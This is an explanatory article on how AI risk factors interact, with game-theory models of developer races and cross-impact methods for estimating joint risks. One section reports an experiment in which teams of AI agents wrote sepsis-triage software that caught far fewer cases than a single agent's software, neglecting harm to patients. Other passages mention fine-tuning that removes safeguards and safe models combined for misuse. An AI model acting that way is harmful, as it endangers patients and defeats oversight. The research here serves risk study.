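# How AI Risk Factors Interact, and How Coordination Failures in AI Governance Are Modelled

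## What are risk factors, interaction effects and coordination failures?

Artificial intelligence (AI) creates several kinds of danger, including cyberattacks, manipulation, help with biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI systems. Most documents list these dangers separately, which makes them easy to divide among specialists but hides how they affect each other. For example, a company that rushes to release a model before its rivals may skimp on security. Thieves can then copy the model, and the copy can end up with people who want to use it for attacks. Researchers who study such connections borrow methods from epidemiology, safety engineering and climate science. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to explain why the company rushes.

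### Hazards, risk factors and harms

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety engineering to the most capable AI models, uses that field's definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

An AI model's ability to find exploitable flaws in hospital software is a hazard. If someone uses the model to shut down a hospital's records, that attack is a hazardous event, and the harm is what happens to patients who then go without treatment. A risk factor is a condition that changes the probability or severity of the harm. Weak security at the developer (the company that built the model) is a risk factor because it makes the model easier to steal. A hospital's lack of backups is another because it makes the consequences of an attack worse, although it doesn't help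 cause one.

The distinction between hazards and risk factors is partly a matter of convention. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes hazards as conditions that can result in a system producing harm, and by that description weak security might also be a hazard. The distinction between conditions and harms matters more, because listing "weak security" and "attacks on hospitals" as separate dangers partly counts the same danger twice.

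The European Union's code of practice for AI providers makes a similar distinction. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also examine sources of risk other than a model's capabilities, such as its tendency to hallucinate, or produce false statements.

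There are usually several steps between a hazard and a very large harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the initial failure, its spread, the failure of the barrier that should have stopped it, and the loss of realistic ways to recover. They call for a separate explanation of each step, because evidence for one does not automatically support the whole pathway. The same division helps show where a risk factor acts. In the hospital example, weak security acts near the start and missing backups act near the end, so evidence that one matters is not evidence about the other.

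### Measuring an interaction effect

Two risk factors interact when their joint effect differs from what their separate effects would lead one to expect. Everything then hangs on what "expect" means. Suppose that the yearly probability of some serious incident depends on two factors, A and B, in the following way (the figures are only an illustration):

| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 2% | 5% |
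| A present | 6% | 20% |

One way to calculate the expected risk is to add the factors' separate effects. Factor A alone adds 4 percentage points to the baseline of 2%, and factor B alone adds 3, so both together should give 2 + 4 + 3 = 9%. The actual risk is 20%, which leaves an interaction effect of 11 percentage points. Another way is to multiply the effects. Factor A triples the baseline and factor B multiplies it by 2.5, so both together should give 2% × 3 × 2.5 = 15%. The interaction is much smaller on this scale, since the actual risk is a third higher than expected.

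Let p₀ be the risk with neither factor, p(A) the risk with only A, p(B) the risk with only B, and p(AB) the risk with both. The additive measure of interaction is p(AB) − p(A) − p(B) + p₀, where zero means no interaction. The multiplicative measure is p(AB) × p₀ ÷ (p(A) × p(B)), where one means no interaction.

The choice of scale can even reverse the sign of the interaction. If the joint risk in the table had been 12%, it would have been above the additive prediction but below the multiplicative one. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives a real example from lung cancer data. The risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% for non-smokers exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for smokers without asbestos exposure and 4.5% for smokers with it. Addition predicts about 1.5% for the last group and multiplication about 5.8%, so smoking and asbestos interact positively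 on the additive scale and negatively on the multiplicative scale.

VanderWeele and Knol recommend looking at both scales, but they regard the additive one as more relevant to decisions about where to intervene, because it shows how many cases an intervention would prevent. Removing asbestos from a smoker's home lowers the risk by about 3.6 percentage points, compared with less than 0.6 for a non-smoker. Ratios alone would wrongly favour the non-smoker's home, since asbestos multiplies a non-smoker's risk by six and a smoker's by less than five. In the illustrative table, removing factor B lowers the risk by 3 points where A is absent and 14 where A is present. The difference of 11 points is the additive interaction.

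The same tutorial shows that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. So saying that two AI risks "interact" tells readers very little without also saying what their combined effect is compared with.

The arithmetic also assumes that the four probabilities differ because of the two factors, not because of some other difference between the groups. Epidemiologists can count lung cancer cases and adjust for such differences. There are no cases to count for AI catastrophes that have never happened, so the four probabilities have to come from expert judgement or a model.

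### Four patterns that are easy to confuse

Writers on risk use "interaction" for several relations, and the calculation above measures only one of them.

One harm can cause another. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of a cyber disruption that compromises biosafety procedures in research laboratories. Stopping the disruption, or shielding the laboratories from it, would prevent the second harm.

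Two harms can also have a common cause. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure, their failures may be correlated. For example, two banks that rely on the same faulty model may fail at the same time, although neither caused the other's failure. Replacing the model helps both banks, which rescuing only one of them would not do.

In a feedback loop, a chain of causes returns to its starting point and strengthens or weakens it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts and let them revise their scores after reading each other's comments. One participant suggested that competitive pressure might worsen geopolitical tensions, or the other way round. If both are true, each makes the other worse. Other loops are stabilising, as when an accident leads to stricter rules that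 make the next accident less likely. In systems theory, a self-strengthening loop is called "positive" even when its results are bad, but Mengesha uses "negative feedback loop" for a vicious circle in which neglected monitoring becomes less useful and therefore attracts even less money.

Finally, one factor can change the effect of another, which is an interaction effect in the strict sense. For example, weak security matters much more when the model it protects can plan a cyberattack than when the model can do no damage. This kind of interaction doesn't require either factor to cause the other, or a feedback loop between them.

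An observer who sees only that two dangers rise together cannot tell which of these patterns applies, and the usual labels do not help much. Climate researchers have already faced this problem. *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021) examined recent special reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and found official definitions for only two types of complex risk. The reports also used at least a dozen other terms, mostly according to the preferences of individual authors. "Cascading risk" covered both one-way chains and chains with feedback, and "compound risk" could refer to events that coincide or to events that follow one another. "Cascading", "compound" and "systemic" now appear in writing about AI as well, where readers also have to rely on the description of a risk to identify its mechanism.

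### Externalities, public goods and two games

Competition between developers is the situation that game theory describes when it models coordination failures. It is also a risk factor that affects other risk factors, because a developer in a hurry may test less and secure its models less well. The definition of competitive dynamics in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes this effect, since it describes a race that raises the risk of unsafe releases.

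A developer may accept more danger than it would like partly because much of the danger falls on other people. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person taking it, who therefore has little reason to weigh it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a market failure because many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to spend money on preventing them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies the idea to speed. Its model defines the "hazard externality" as the part of the danger from a developer's haste that others bear, and separates it from the developer's wish to win the contest for first place.

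A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. A shared warning system for AI incidents would be an example. Each party is tempted to let the others pay, which economists call free riding.

Game theorists usually start from the simplest possible case. Two developers each choose once, without a binding agreement, between restraint and racing. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the developer whose choices label the rows, and the second is the rival's. Higher is better. In the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs are these:

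| Own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Race | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival shows restraint, racing yields 4 and restraint yields 3. If the rival races, racing yields 2 and restraint yields 1. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for the rival, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3. Mutual racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by switching to racing.

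The assurance game looks almost the same:

| Own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Race | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the order of the two best payoffs has changed. A developer still does badly if it alone shows restraint, but it now prefers shared restraint to racing ahead alone, perhaps because it fears an accident more than it values first place. Its best choice is to do whatever its rival does. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both developers prefer mutual restraint.

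Two developers who both prefer mutual restraint can still fail to reach it if each reasonably doubts the other. If a developer puts the probability of restraint by its rival at q, its expected payoff is 4q + 1(1 − q) from restraint and 3q + 2(1 − q) from racing. Restraint has the higher expected payoff only when q is above one half. This threshold depends on the payoffs. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a version where a stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. In that version, hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if a hunter is more than 75% sure that the partner will do the same.

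### The strict and the loose sense of "coordination failure"

Economists define a coordination failure fairly exactly. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, sought to explain how an economy can get stuck with low activity when everyone would be better off with more. In their account, a coordination failure occurs when participants are in one equilibrium although another would be better for all of them. Nobody moves, because nobody gains by moving alone. Mutual racing is a coordination failure in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no better equilibrium to move to.

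Cooper and John also show that externalities, which they call spillovers, are enough to make an equilibrium inefficient. Several equilibria can exist only if, over some range, each participant's best action rises with the actions of the others, which they call strategic complementarity. Applied to AI, this would mean that a developer wants to go faster when its rivals go faster, and would want to slow down if they did.

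Their model lets participants choose any level of activity instead of just two, which reveals a complication that the small tables don't show. When each participant's activity hurts the others, as speed might in AI development, they all prefer the equilibrium with the least activity. They would all do better still at some lower level, but that level is not an equilibrium because each would be tempted to depart from it. Reaching the best equilibrium can therefore fix the coordination failure in the strict sense while leaving part of the externality in place.

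Policy writing uses the term much more loosely, for almost any outcome that is worse for everyone than one they could have reached together. Mengesha's paper, for example, argues that developers and governments invest too little in preparing a joint response to AI emergencies because the benefits are diffuse and the costs concentrated, which invites free riding and creates a high risk of "coordination failure". Such free riding suggests a prisoner's dilemma. But Mengesha also cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when the threshold for catastrophe was uncertain, even among people who preferred the cooperative outcome. The paper explains this result by each person's lower expectation that the others would act, which fits an assurance game instead.

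Calling preparedness a public good, as Mengesha does, leaves open whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Suppose ten developers can each pay 2 towards a warning system, and each payment improves the system by an amount worth 1 to every developer. A payment then creates 10 in benefits, but the payer gets back only 1 of its 2. Not paying is best whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. Suppose instead that the system works only if all ten pay, and is then worth 10 to each. A developer now does best to pay if it expects the other nine to pay, and to keep its money if it expects any of them not to. Everyone paying is therefore an equilibrium in this version, but not in the first.

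A policy paper that uses "coordination failure" loosely may therefore be describing either game, sometimes because the writer hasn't chosen between them, and researchers disagree about which one fits AI. Which game applies affects what a remedy has to do. In the assurance game, credible news that the rival will hold back can be enough to persuade a developer to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, racing is still the better choice after such news, and only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, will alter that.

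## Which AI risk factors reinforce one another?

Writers on AI risk often name competition between developers as the factor that makes other dangers worse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides catastrophic risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and systems that escape human control. Most of the paper treats these dangers separately, but a short discussion near the end uses imagined scenarios to connect them. Researchers have since described many more connections but measured very few.

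### From competition to stolen models

In the first scenario, an AI race leads to weak information security, which allows a model to be leaked and misused. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce the scenario with the word "Imagine" and give no data or incidents to support it. The argument is plausible, but it depends on several steps, so a strong effect at the start can be much weaker by the end.

Suppose, for illustration, that a race doubles the probability that a developer has weak security, from 20% to 40%. If thieves succeed against 10% of developers with weak security and 2% of those with strong security, and one stolen model in four leads to a serious attack, the probability of an attack by this route rises from 0.9% to 1.3%. The risk grows by less than half, although weak security becomes twice as common, because developers with strong security sometimes lose models too. The increase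 would be larger if the race also gave thieves a more dangerous model to steal.

Only argument and expert opinion support the first link, from competition to weak security. The argument is that most of the benefit of a developer's caution goes to other people, which is the externality described earlier. In the survey behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts named race pressure and the advantages of moving first as conditions that enable the most severe risks. They did so in written comments, which don't measure how much security a developer gives up for each month it gains.

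Weak security makes theft easier almost by definition, but the size of the effect is not obvious. When Hendrycks and colleagues present the chain, they cite no case of a rushed developer losing a model to people who then used it in an attack.

Experimental evidence supports the last link, from possession of a model to misuse. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, cites research in which basic fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, removed the safeguards from openly available models. Somebody with a stolen copy could do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. These were designs on a computer, and the experiment did not test the further obstacles to making and using such substances.

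Both experiments apply equally to models that developers publish on purpose. Kilian treats the custom of open release as a separate cause of proliferation, one that better security does not address.

### When capability work passes for safety work

Hendrycks and colleagues also imagine a research team under intense competition in an organisation with poor safety practices. The team mistakes general improvements in its models for progress on safety. More capable models therefore arrive sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control them. The faster pace also increases the competitive pressure, so developers put even less effort into control, and eventually one of them releases a powerful system that humans cannot restrain. Both this scenario and the theft scenario are arguments without data, but only this one contains a feedback loop.

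*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers with the organisations behind the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. "Normalization of deviance" is a sociological term for the way people get used to breaking their own safety standards when nothing bad happens at first. Barkett and colleagues conclude that AI developers face the same structural pressures, however capable their systems become. Their conclusion rests on an analogy, and three disasters can't show how often organisations under similar pressure avoid one.

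The best experimental evidence that organisation affects safety comes from teams of AI agents rather than companies. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model and doing the same jobs. In one job, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both, so the agents had to choose. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, and the researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

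Software from teams of agents running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software from a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. This is a measured interaction effect in the strict sense, because the harm from working in a team was 58 points greater with Mythos Preview than with Sonnet 4.6.

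The effect of teamwork on each model depended on the task, and more capable models did not always lose more points. In a second job, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others lost between 12 and 17. A test on one job would therefore have been a poor guide to the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They checked whether any agent in a run had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. In a statistical analysis across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the advantage to 4 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it.

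That percentage should be treated with some caution because the behaviours were labelled by another AI model that knew how each run had ended, although its instructions required it to quote evidence from the transcripts. The researchers also didn't control which runs included a test of the complete program, so testing may partly reflect that a run was already going well. They did control whether a team had a safety lead with authority to change any file, and appointing one raised the score by 26 points on average. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. On the recommender job, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

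All five models came from Anthropic, and no team faced a competitor. The experiment therefore supports the claim that dividing up work can weaken safety, but it does not test the effect of a race or the mislabelling of research that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

Combining models can also help an attacker. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Erik Jones and colleagues in which two individually safe models could together carry out misuse tasks that neither managed reliably alone. A safety test of either model alone would have missed that danger.

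### Structural causes and feedback loops

Kilian looks beyond accidents and attacks to the social conditions around them, and divides these "structural" risks into three classes. In the first, "antecedent structural causes", existing norms or incentives shape what people do with AI. For example, a company may release an untested model because it fears a competitor. In the second, "antecedent AI system causes", the technology changes society. For example, recommendation algorithms may polarise voters, or better detection of hidden nuclear weapons may make a first strike more attractive. The third class is harmful feedback loops, which Kilian lists separately because they can drive escalation.

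The paper's main example of a feedback loop involves companies and governments. Companies deploy AI faster to stay ahead of each other, and governments invest more in AI for national security. This investment intensifies the commercial race, which gives governments another reason to invest.

Kilian supports the idea of such loops with recent history. China removed barriers between civilian research and its armed forces, which increased American distrust. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, which encouraged a black market and faster development of Chinese chips. These events happened, but Kilian's account doesn't establish how much each one contributed to the next. China, for instance, had other reasons to want its own chip industry.

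The classification also depends on where one starts the causal chain. An unsafe release has a structural cause if the chain starts with the race, but an AI system cause if it starts with the impressive model that set off the race. Kilian admits that this is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem".

A causal loop diagram can show how risk factors affect one another without establishing which came first. Each arrow is marked plus if more of the cause produces more of the effect, and minus if it produces less. If the signs around a loop multiply to a plus, the loop reinforces itself. For example, disinformation and trust each reduce the other, so both arrows are minus and their product is plus. A rise in disinformation therefore tends to produce a further rise by lowering trust.

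The signs in the diagram don't show how strong the loop is. Suppose each extra unit of haste among developers leads, after one trip round the loop, to another half unit. The total is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which approaches 2 units. If each unit leads to g more units instead, the total approaches 1 ÷ (1 − g), as long as g is below one. If g is one or more, haste keeps growing until something outside the loop limits it. The same diagram can therefore represent either a mild problem or a runaway race. Kilian suggests tracking structural change with an index built from proxy measures and expert judgement, but doesn't estimate g for any loop.

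Many accounts of AI risk describe factors that make other risks worse, which is a looser idea than a feedback loop. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes competition, accidents, corporate indifference and coordination failures as "risk amplifiers" that make every other risk more likely and more severe. Grey and Segerie support this with a literature review and argument. Even if they are right, the other risks may share a common cause without reinforcing one another.

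### Dependence on the same models

Sometimes the common cause is a piece of technology. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, borrow the idea of systemic risk from finance, where it means the breakdown of a whole system instead of its separate parts. They distinguish four levels at which AI can create it:

| Level | How the harm spreads | Example |
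|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many services depend on one model and share its faults | One biased model distorts hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Multiple models | Different models fail in similar or connected ways | Trading systems with similar training data all sell at once |
| Model and platform | A large online platform spreads the output or feeds it back | Recommendation algorithms create echo chambers |
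| Model and institution | An authority builds the model's errors into its decisions | Predictive policing repeats past discrimination |

For the third level they also cite an incident in which the chatbot Grok produced large numbers of non-consensual intimate images on the social network X. The incident shows that a model and a platform can do harm together, but not how large the interaction is, because nobody knows how many such images people would have made and shared if Grok had not been part of X.

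Dependence on a single model is the clearest example of a common cause. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1% chance per year of failing because of a faulty AI model. The expected number of failures is 0.1 per year whether the banks use ten different models or the same one. But the chance that all ten fail in the same year rises from one in a hundred billion billion if the models fail independently to 1% if the banks share a model whose fault brings them all down.

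Sienicki and Sienicki state the general rule that the expected total loss equals the sum of the expected individual losses, even when failures are correlated. Shared dependence therefore changes the chance of a very bad year but not the average loss. This holds only if the individual losses stay the same, and they may not. Healthy banks can rescue one that fails alone, but if all ten fail together, nobody is left to help, and the total loss is larger than from ten separate failures.

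Buying models from different suppliers would reduce this danger, but perhaps by less than the calculation suggests, because models with similar designs or training data can make the same mistakes. The table includes its second level for this reason.

Hacker and colleagues use the four levels to criticise the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. They object that a smaller model can be more dangerous if essential services depend on it. They argue from the history of finance, where researchers have long looked for systemic risk in the connections between banks.

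### Interactions that contain harm

Connections between systems can worsen a failure or help contain it. In the failure-mode analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki, a power cut can disrupt communications, and the loss of communications can delay repairs to the power supply. But connections also give a damaged system access to other suppliers, emergency services and outside expertise, which can absorb the disruption or stop it from spreading. AI also has mixed effects on security, because it can find software flaws for both attackers and defenders.

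In network models by Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), failures cascade between linked networks, and the linked networks are more fragile than each would be alone. This result is mathematical, so applying it to a real power grid requires evidence about what depends on what and which backups would still work. Several backups may fail together if they all need the same telephone network.

Even a cascade that reaches the whole world need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki consider three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation without any possible recovery, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. They write the total probability in two parts:

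P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Here Q is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes once a catastrophe has happened. The last term covers gradual routes, such as handing decisions to AI systems little by little until people can no longer take them back.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that the probability of a catastrophe is 10% and Q is 98%. The first part of the formula is then 0.2%. If interactions between risks double the probability of catastrophe and leave Q unchanged, the result is 0.4%. If they also damage the institutions needed for recovery, so that Q falls to 90%, the result is 2%, ten times the original figure. An argument that AI risks reinforce each other on the way to a disaster is therefore incomplete without a reason why people could not recover afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate either number,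 and their analysis is entirely conceptual.

### What experts have judged

The data are missing, but two large studies from 2026 collected expert opinion on AI risks. Of the two, *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia et al., 2026) came closer to asking about causal chains. It used the Futures Wheel, a method in which participants list a technology's direct consequences, then the consequences of those, and so on until they reach effects on society as a whole. One chain began with a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, continued with family quarrels and lawsuits over the avatar, and ended with overloaded courts.

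AI agents went through this process 30 times for each of four products: a chatbot companion, an AI toy, the griefbot and an app for arranging one's own death. Separately, 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the exercise, some with AI assistance. Then 170 specialists rated 103 risks from the agents, and another 120 rated 89 risks from the human sessions. Seven senior figures also ranked risks in interviews and added 19 of their own. The experts in the sessions came up with fewer risks than the agents did. Their risks were usually less systemic, but the raters considered them more likely.

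This is roughly the difference one would expect from longer chains. If each of three steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the last is 12.5%. However, the raters scored the risks and not the steps that led to them, so the study does not show which links they found convincing. All four products also offer users personal support, and the results provide little evidence about races between developers or about stolen models.

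MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments added no new safeguards. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The five risks with the greatest expected severity were competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

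But the participants rated each risk separately. The full paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that the study did not assess joint probabilities and that some of the risks overlap or interact, although the list put them in separate categories. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

The separate ratings cannot be added up to give an overall risk, because that also depends on how often the risks occur together. Suppose there are 18 risks, each with a probability of 10%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they always occur together, it is 10%. If they overlap as little as possible, at least one is certain to occur, though they cannot all exclude each other because their probabilities add up to 180%. Some double counting is also likely.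 An AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", as the paper acknowledges.

Survey participants also estimated the risks if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. The estimated probability of catastrophe fell from about 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics, and from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. Participants imagined precautions against all the risks at once, so these figures don't show whether calming the race would make attacks less likely. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask how likely a catastrophic attack would be if the race slowed down and everything else stayed the same.

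## How does cross-impact analysis estimate interactions?

In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how likely each event on a list is, and then how likely it would be if any one of the others happened. The MIT survey collected only the first kind of estimate. The second kind goes into a cross-impact matrix, a table that shows how much each event would change the probability of every other event.

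Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966. Their first version was a card game called *Future*, in which probabilities, a special die and the events already played determined what happened next. Programmers at the University of California, Los Angeles turned the game into a computer program in 1968. Business forecasters and intelligence analysts later developed their own versions.

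### A worked example

The analyst first chooses the events. Gordon recommended 10 to 40, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let R be an intensified race between AI developers, S a serious security lapse at one of them, and M a major misuse incident, all within the same few years. The probabilities that follow are invented.

Experts first give each event an initial probability, say 60% for R, 20% for S and 10% for M. These must be overall probabilities that already allow for whatever else might happen. If an expert instead estimates the chance of a lapse assuming there is no race, the calculation will be wrong.

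The experts then estimate conditional probabilities. Suppose they say that the probability of a lapse given a race, written P(S given R), is 28%, and that P(M given S) is 30%. Before using these numbers, the analyst checks whether they are coherent, which means that they could all be true together. The overall probability of a lapse has to equal the part that comes with a race plus the part that comes without one:

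20% = 28% × 60% + P(S given not R) × 40%

The first product is 16.8%, which leaves 3.2% for lapses without a race, so P(S given not R) must be 8%. The same reasoning gives P(M given not S) = 5%. If the experts had estimated P(S given not R) at 15%, at least one of their numbers would have to change.

Coherence also limits the conditional probabilities. R and S cannot both happen more often than S happens, so their joint probability is at most 20%, and P(S given R) is at most 20% ÷ 60%, or 33.3%. An expert who puts P(S given R) at 50% must also raise the overall probability of a lapse to at least 30%.

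Estimates can satisfy every two-event limit and still contradict each other. Suppose the experts also put P(M given R) at 3%, which is within those limits. The probability of a misuse incident accompanied by a lapse is 30% × 20% = 6%. The probability of a lapse outside a race is only 3.2%, so at least 2.8 percentage points of that 6% must fall within a race. P(M given R) must therefore be at least 2.8% ÷ 60%, or about 4.7%, so 3% contradicts the other estimates.

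If R affects M only through S, the experts don't need to estimate P(M given R) at all. During a race, 28% of cases include a lapse and 72% do not, so the probability of misuse is 28% × 30% + 72% × 5% = 12%. Without a race it is 8% × 30% + 92% × 5% = 7%. The complete matrix looks like this:

| | Probability of R | Probability of S | Probability of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate | 60% | 20% | 10% |
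| If R occurs | – | 28% | 12% |
| If S occurs | 84% | – | 30% |
| If M occurs | 72% | 60% | – |

The lower entries follow from the upper ones by Bayes' rule, the formula for reversing a conditional probability. For example, P(R given S) is 28% × 60% ÷ 20% = 84%.

A computer can now simulate the period thousands of times. In each run it draws a random number to decide whether R happens, uses 28% or 8% for S depending on the result, and then uses 30% or 5% for M. The share of runs that end in a given combination is the estimate of its probability. Twenty events have more than a million combinations, which is why analysts simulate. Three events have only eight, so multiplication is enough:

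| What happens | With the cross-impacts | If the events were independent |
|---|---|---|
| R, S and M | 5.04% | 1.2% |
| R and S only | 11.76% | 10.8% |
| R and M only | 2.16% | 4.8% |
| S and M only | 0.96% | 0.8% |
| R only | 41.04% | 43.2% |
| S only | 2.24% | 7.2% |
| M only | 1.84% | 3.2% |
| None of them | 34.96% | 28.8% |

The chance that all three events happen is more than four times as high as it would be if they were independent, although each event on its own is as likely as before. The chance that none happens also rises. As with the ten banks that share one AI model, the dependence makes both very bad and very good outcomes more common.

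The last step is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes one input and recalculates. If the probability of a race falls from 60% to 30% and the conditional probabilities of S and M stay the same, the probability of misuse falls from 10% to 8.5%. Halving the probability of a lapse instead lowers it to 7.5%. In this example, better security reduces misuse more than making a race less likely does, because a race affects misuse only by making lapses more likely, and some lapses happen without a race.

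### Where the probabilities come from

Analysts often collect the estimates with some form of the Delphi technique, which the MIT survey also used. Experts answer questions anonymously over repeated rounds, typically two to four. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a variant called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which each expert gives a confidence interval as well as a best guess. The same group estimates every parameter in a model, because thinking about one parameter helps with the others. Using a single group seems even more important for a cross-impact matrix, because groups that filled in different cells could easily contradict each other.

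A coherence check finds contradictions but not mistakes that the whole panel shares. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that an expert may overestimate a risk because of a recent, high-profile failure. If every expert on the panel does so, the matrix can pass the check even though its estimates are too high.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, found theoretical arguments that cross-impact analysis gives accurate forecasts, but no empirical studies. The Delphi technique has a better record, at least for near-term forecasts, where it usually beats both the average of individual judgements and unstructured group discussion. They found only one long-term test of Delphi, a 30-year forecast about the mental health profession in the United States, in which participants were right about 14 of 18 scenarios. It is unclear what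 that result implies for conditional probabilities of events that have never happened.

### Two variants that do without probabilities

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced cross-impact balances in 2006. In this method, each factor has several possible states, and experts score how strongly each state of one factor favours or hinders each state of another, typically from −3 to +3. A scenario consists of one state for every factor. To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that each possible state of a factor receives from the other factors' chosen states, and repeats this for every factor. The scenario is self-consistent if every factor's chosen state has a total at least as high as any of its alternatives.

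Suppose the race can be intense or calm, and security weak or strong. An intense race scores +2 for weak security and −2 for strong security, while a calm race scores −1 and +1. Weak security scores +1 for an intense race, because stolen secrets help rivals catch up, and −1 for a calm one. Strong security has the opposite scores. An intense race with weak security is self-consistent, and so is a calm race with strong security. An intense race with strong security is inconsistent because an intense race promotes weak security.

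Like the test for a Nash equilibrium, this test considers one change at a time while everything else stays fixed. As in the assurance game, there are two stable outcomes, and the scores don't show which is more likely.

MICMAC, which Jean-Claude Duperrin and Michel Godet developed in France in the 1970s, finds indirect influences. The analyst writes 1 where one factor directly influences another and 0 where it does not, then multiplies the matrix by itself. In the earlier example, the only direct influences are R on S and S on M. The entry for R on M in the squared matrix adds up the routes from R to M through one intermediate factor. The route through S contributes 1 × 1 and the others contribute 0, so the entry is 1, although R has no direct influence on M. Multiplying by the original matrix again counts three-step routes. Analysts usually continue until the ranking of the factors by total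 influence stops changing.

Many users replace the 1s in the matrix with scores for strength. If R influences S with strength 2 and S influences M with strength 3, the indirect influence of R on M is 2 × 3 = 6. These scores can help rank factors, but they aren't probabilities, and a 6 does not mean twice as much danger as a 3.

### Causal maps, Bayesian networks and pairs of system features

A causal map consists of events and arrows, like the loop diagrams described earlier, and a group can draw one fairly quickly. Koessler and Schuett distinguish it from cross-impact analysis, whose matrix establishes correlations rather than causal influences. They mention a map of AI regulation that shows a loop in which ineffective rules reduce support for new ones. Like most causal maps, it contains no probabilities.

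A Bayesian network combines arrows with probabilities. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. The network for the worked example is R → S → M, and it needs five numbers: P(R), two probabilities for S and two for M. If R also affected M directly, the table for M would need four entries, one for each combination of R and S. An analyst needs those four probabilities to calculate an interaction effect. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends Bayesian approaches for cascading and correlated failures. These approaches also let analysts update expert opinion as data arrive.

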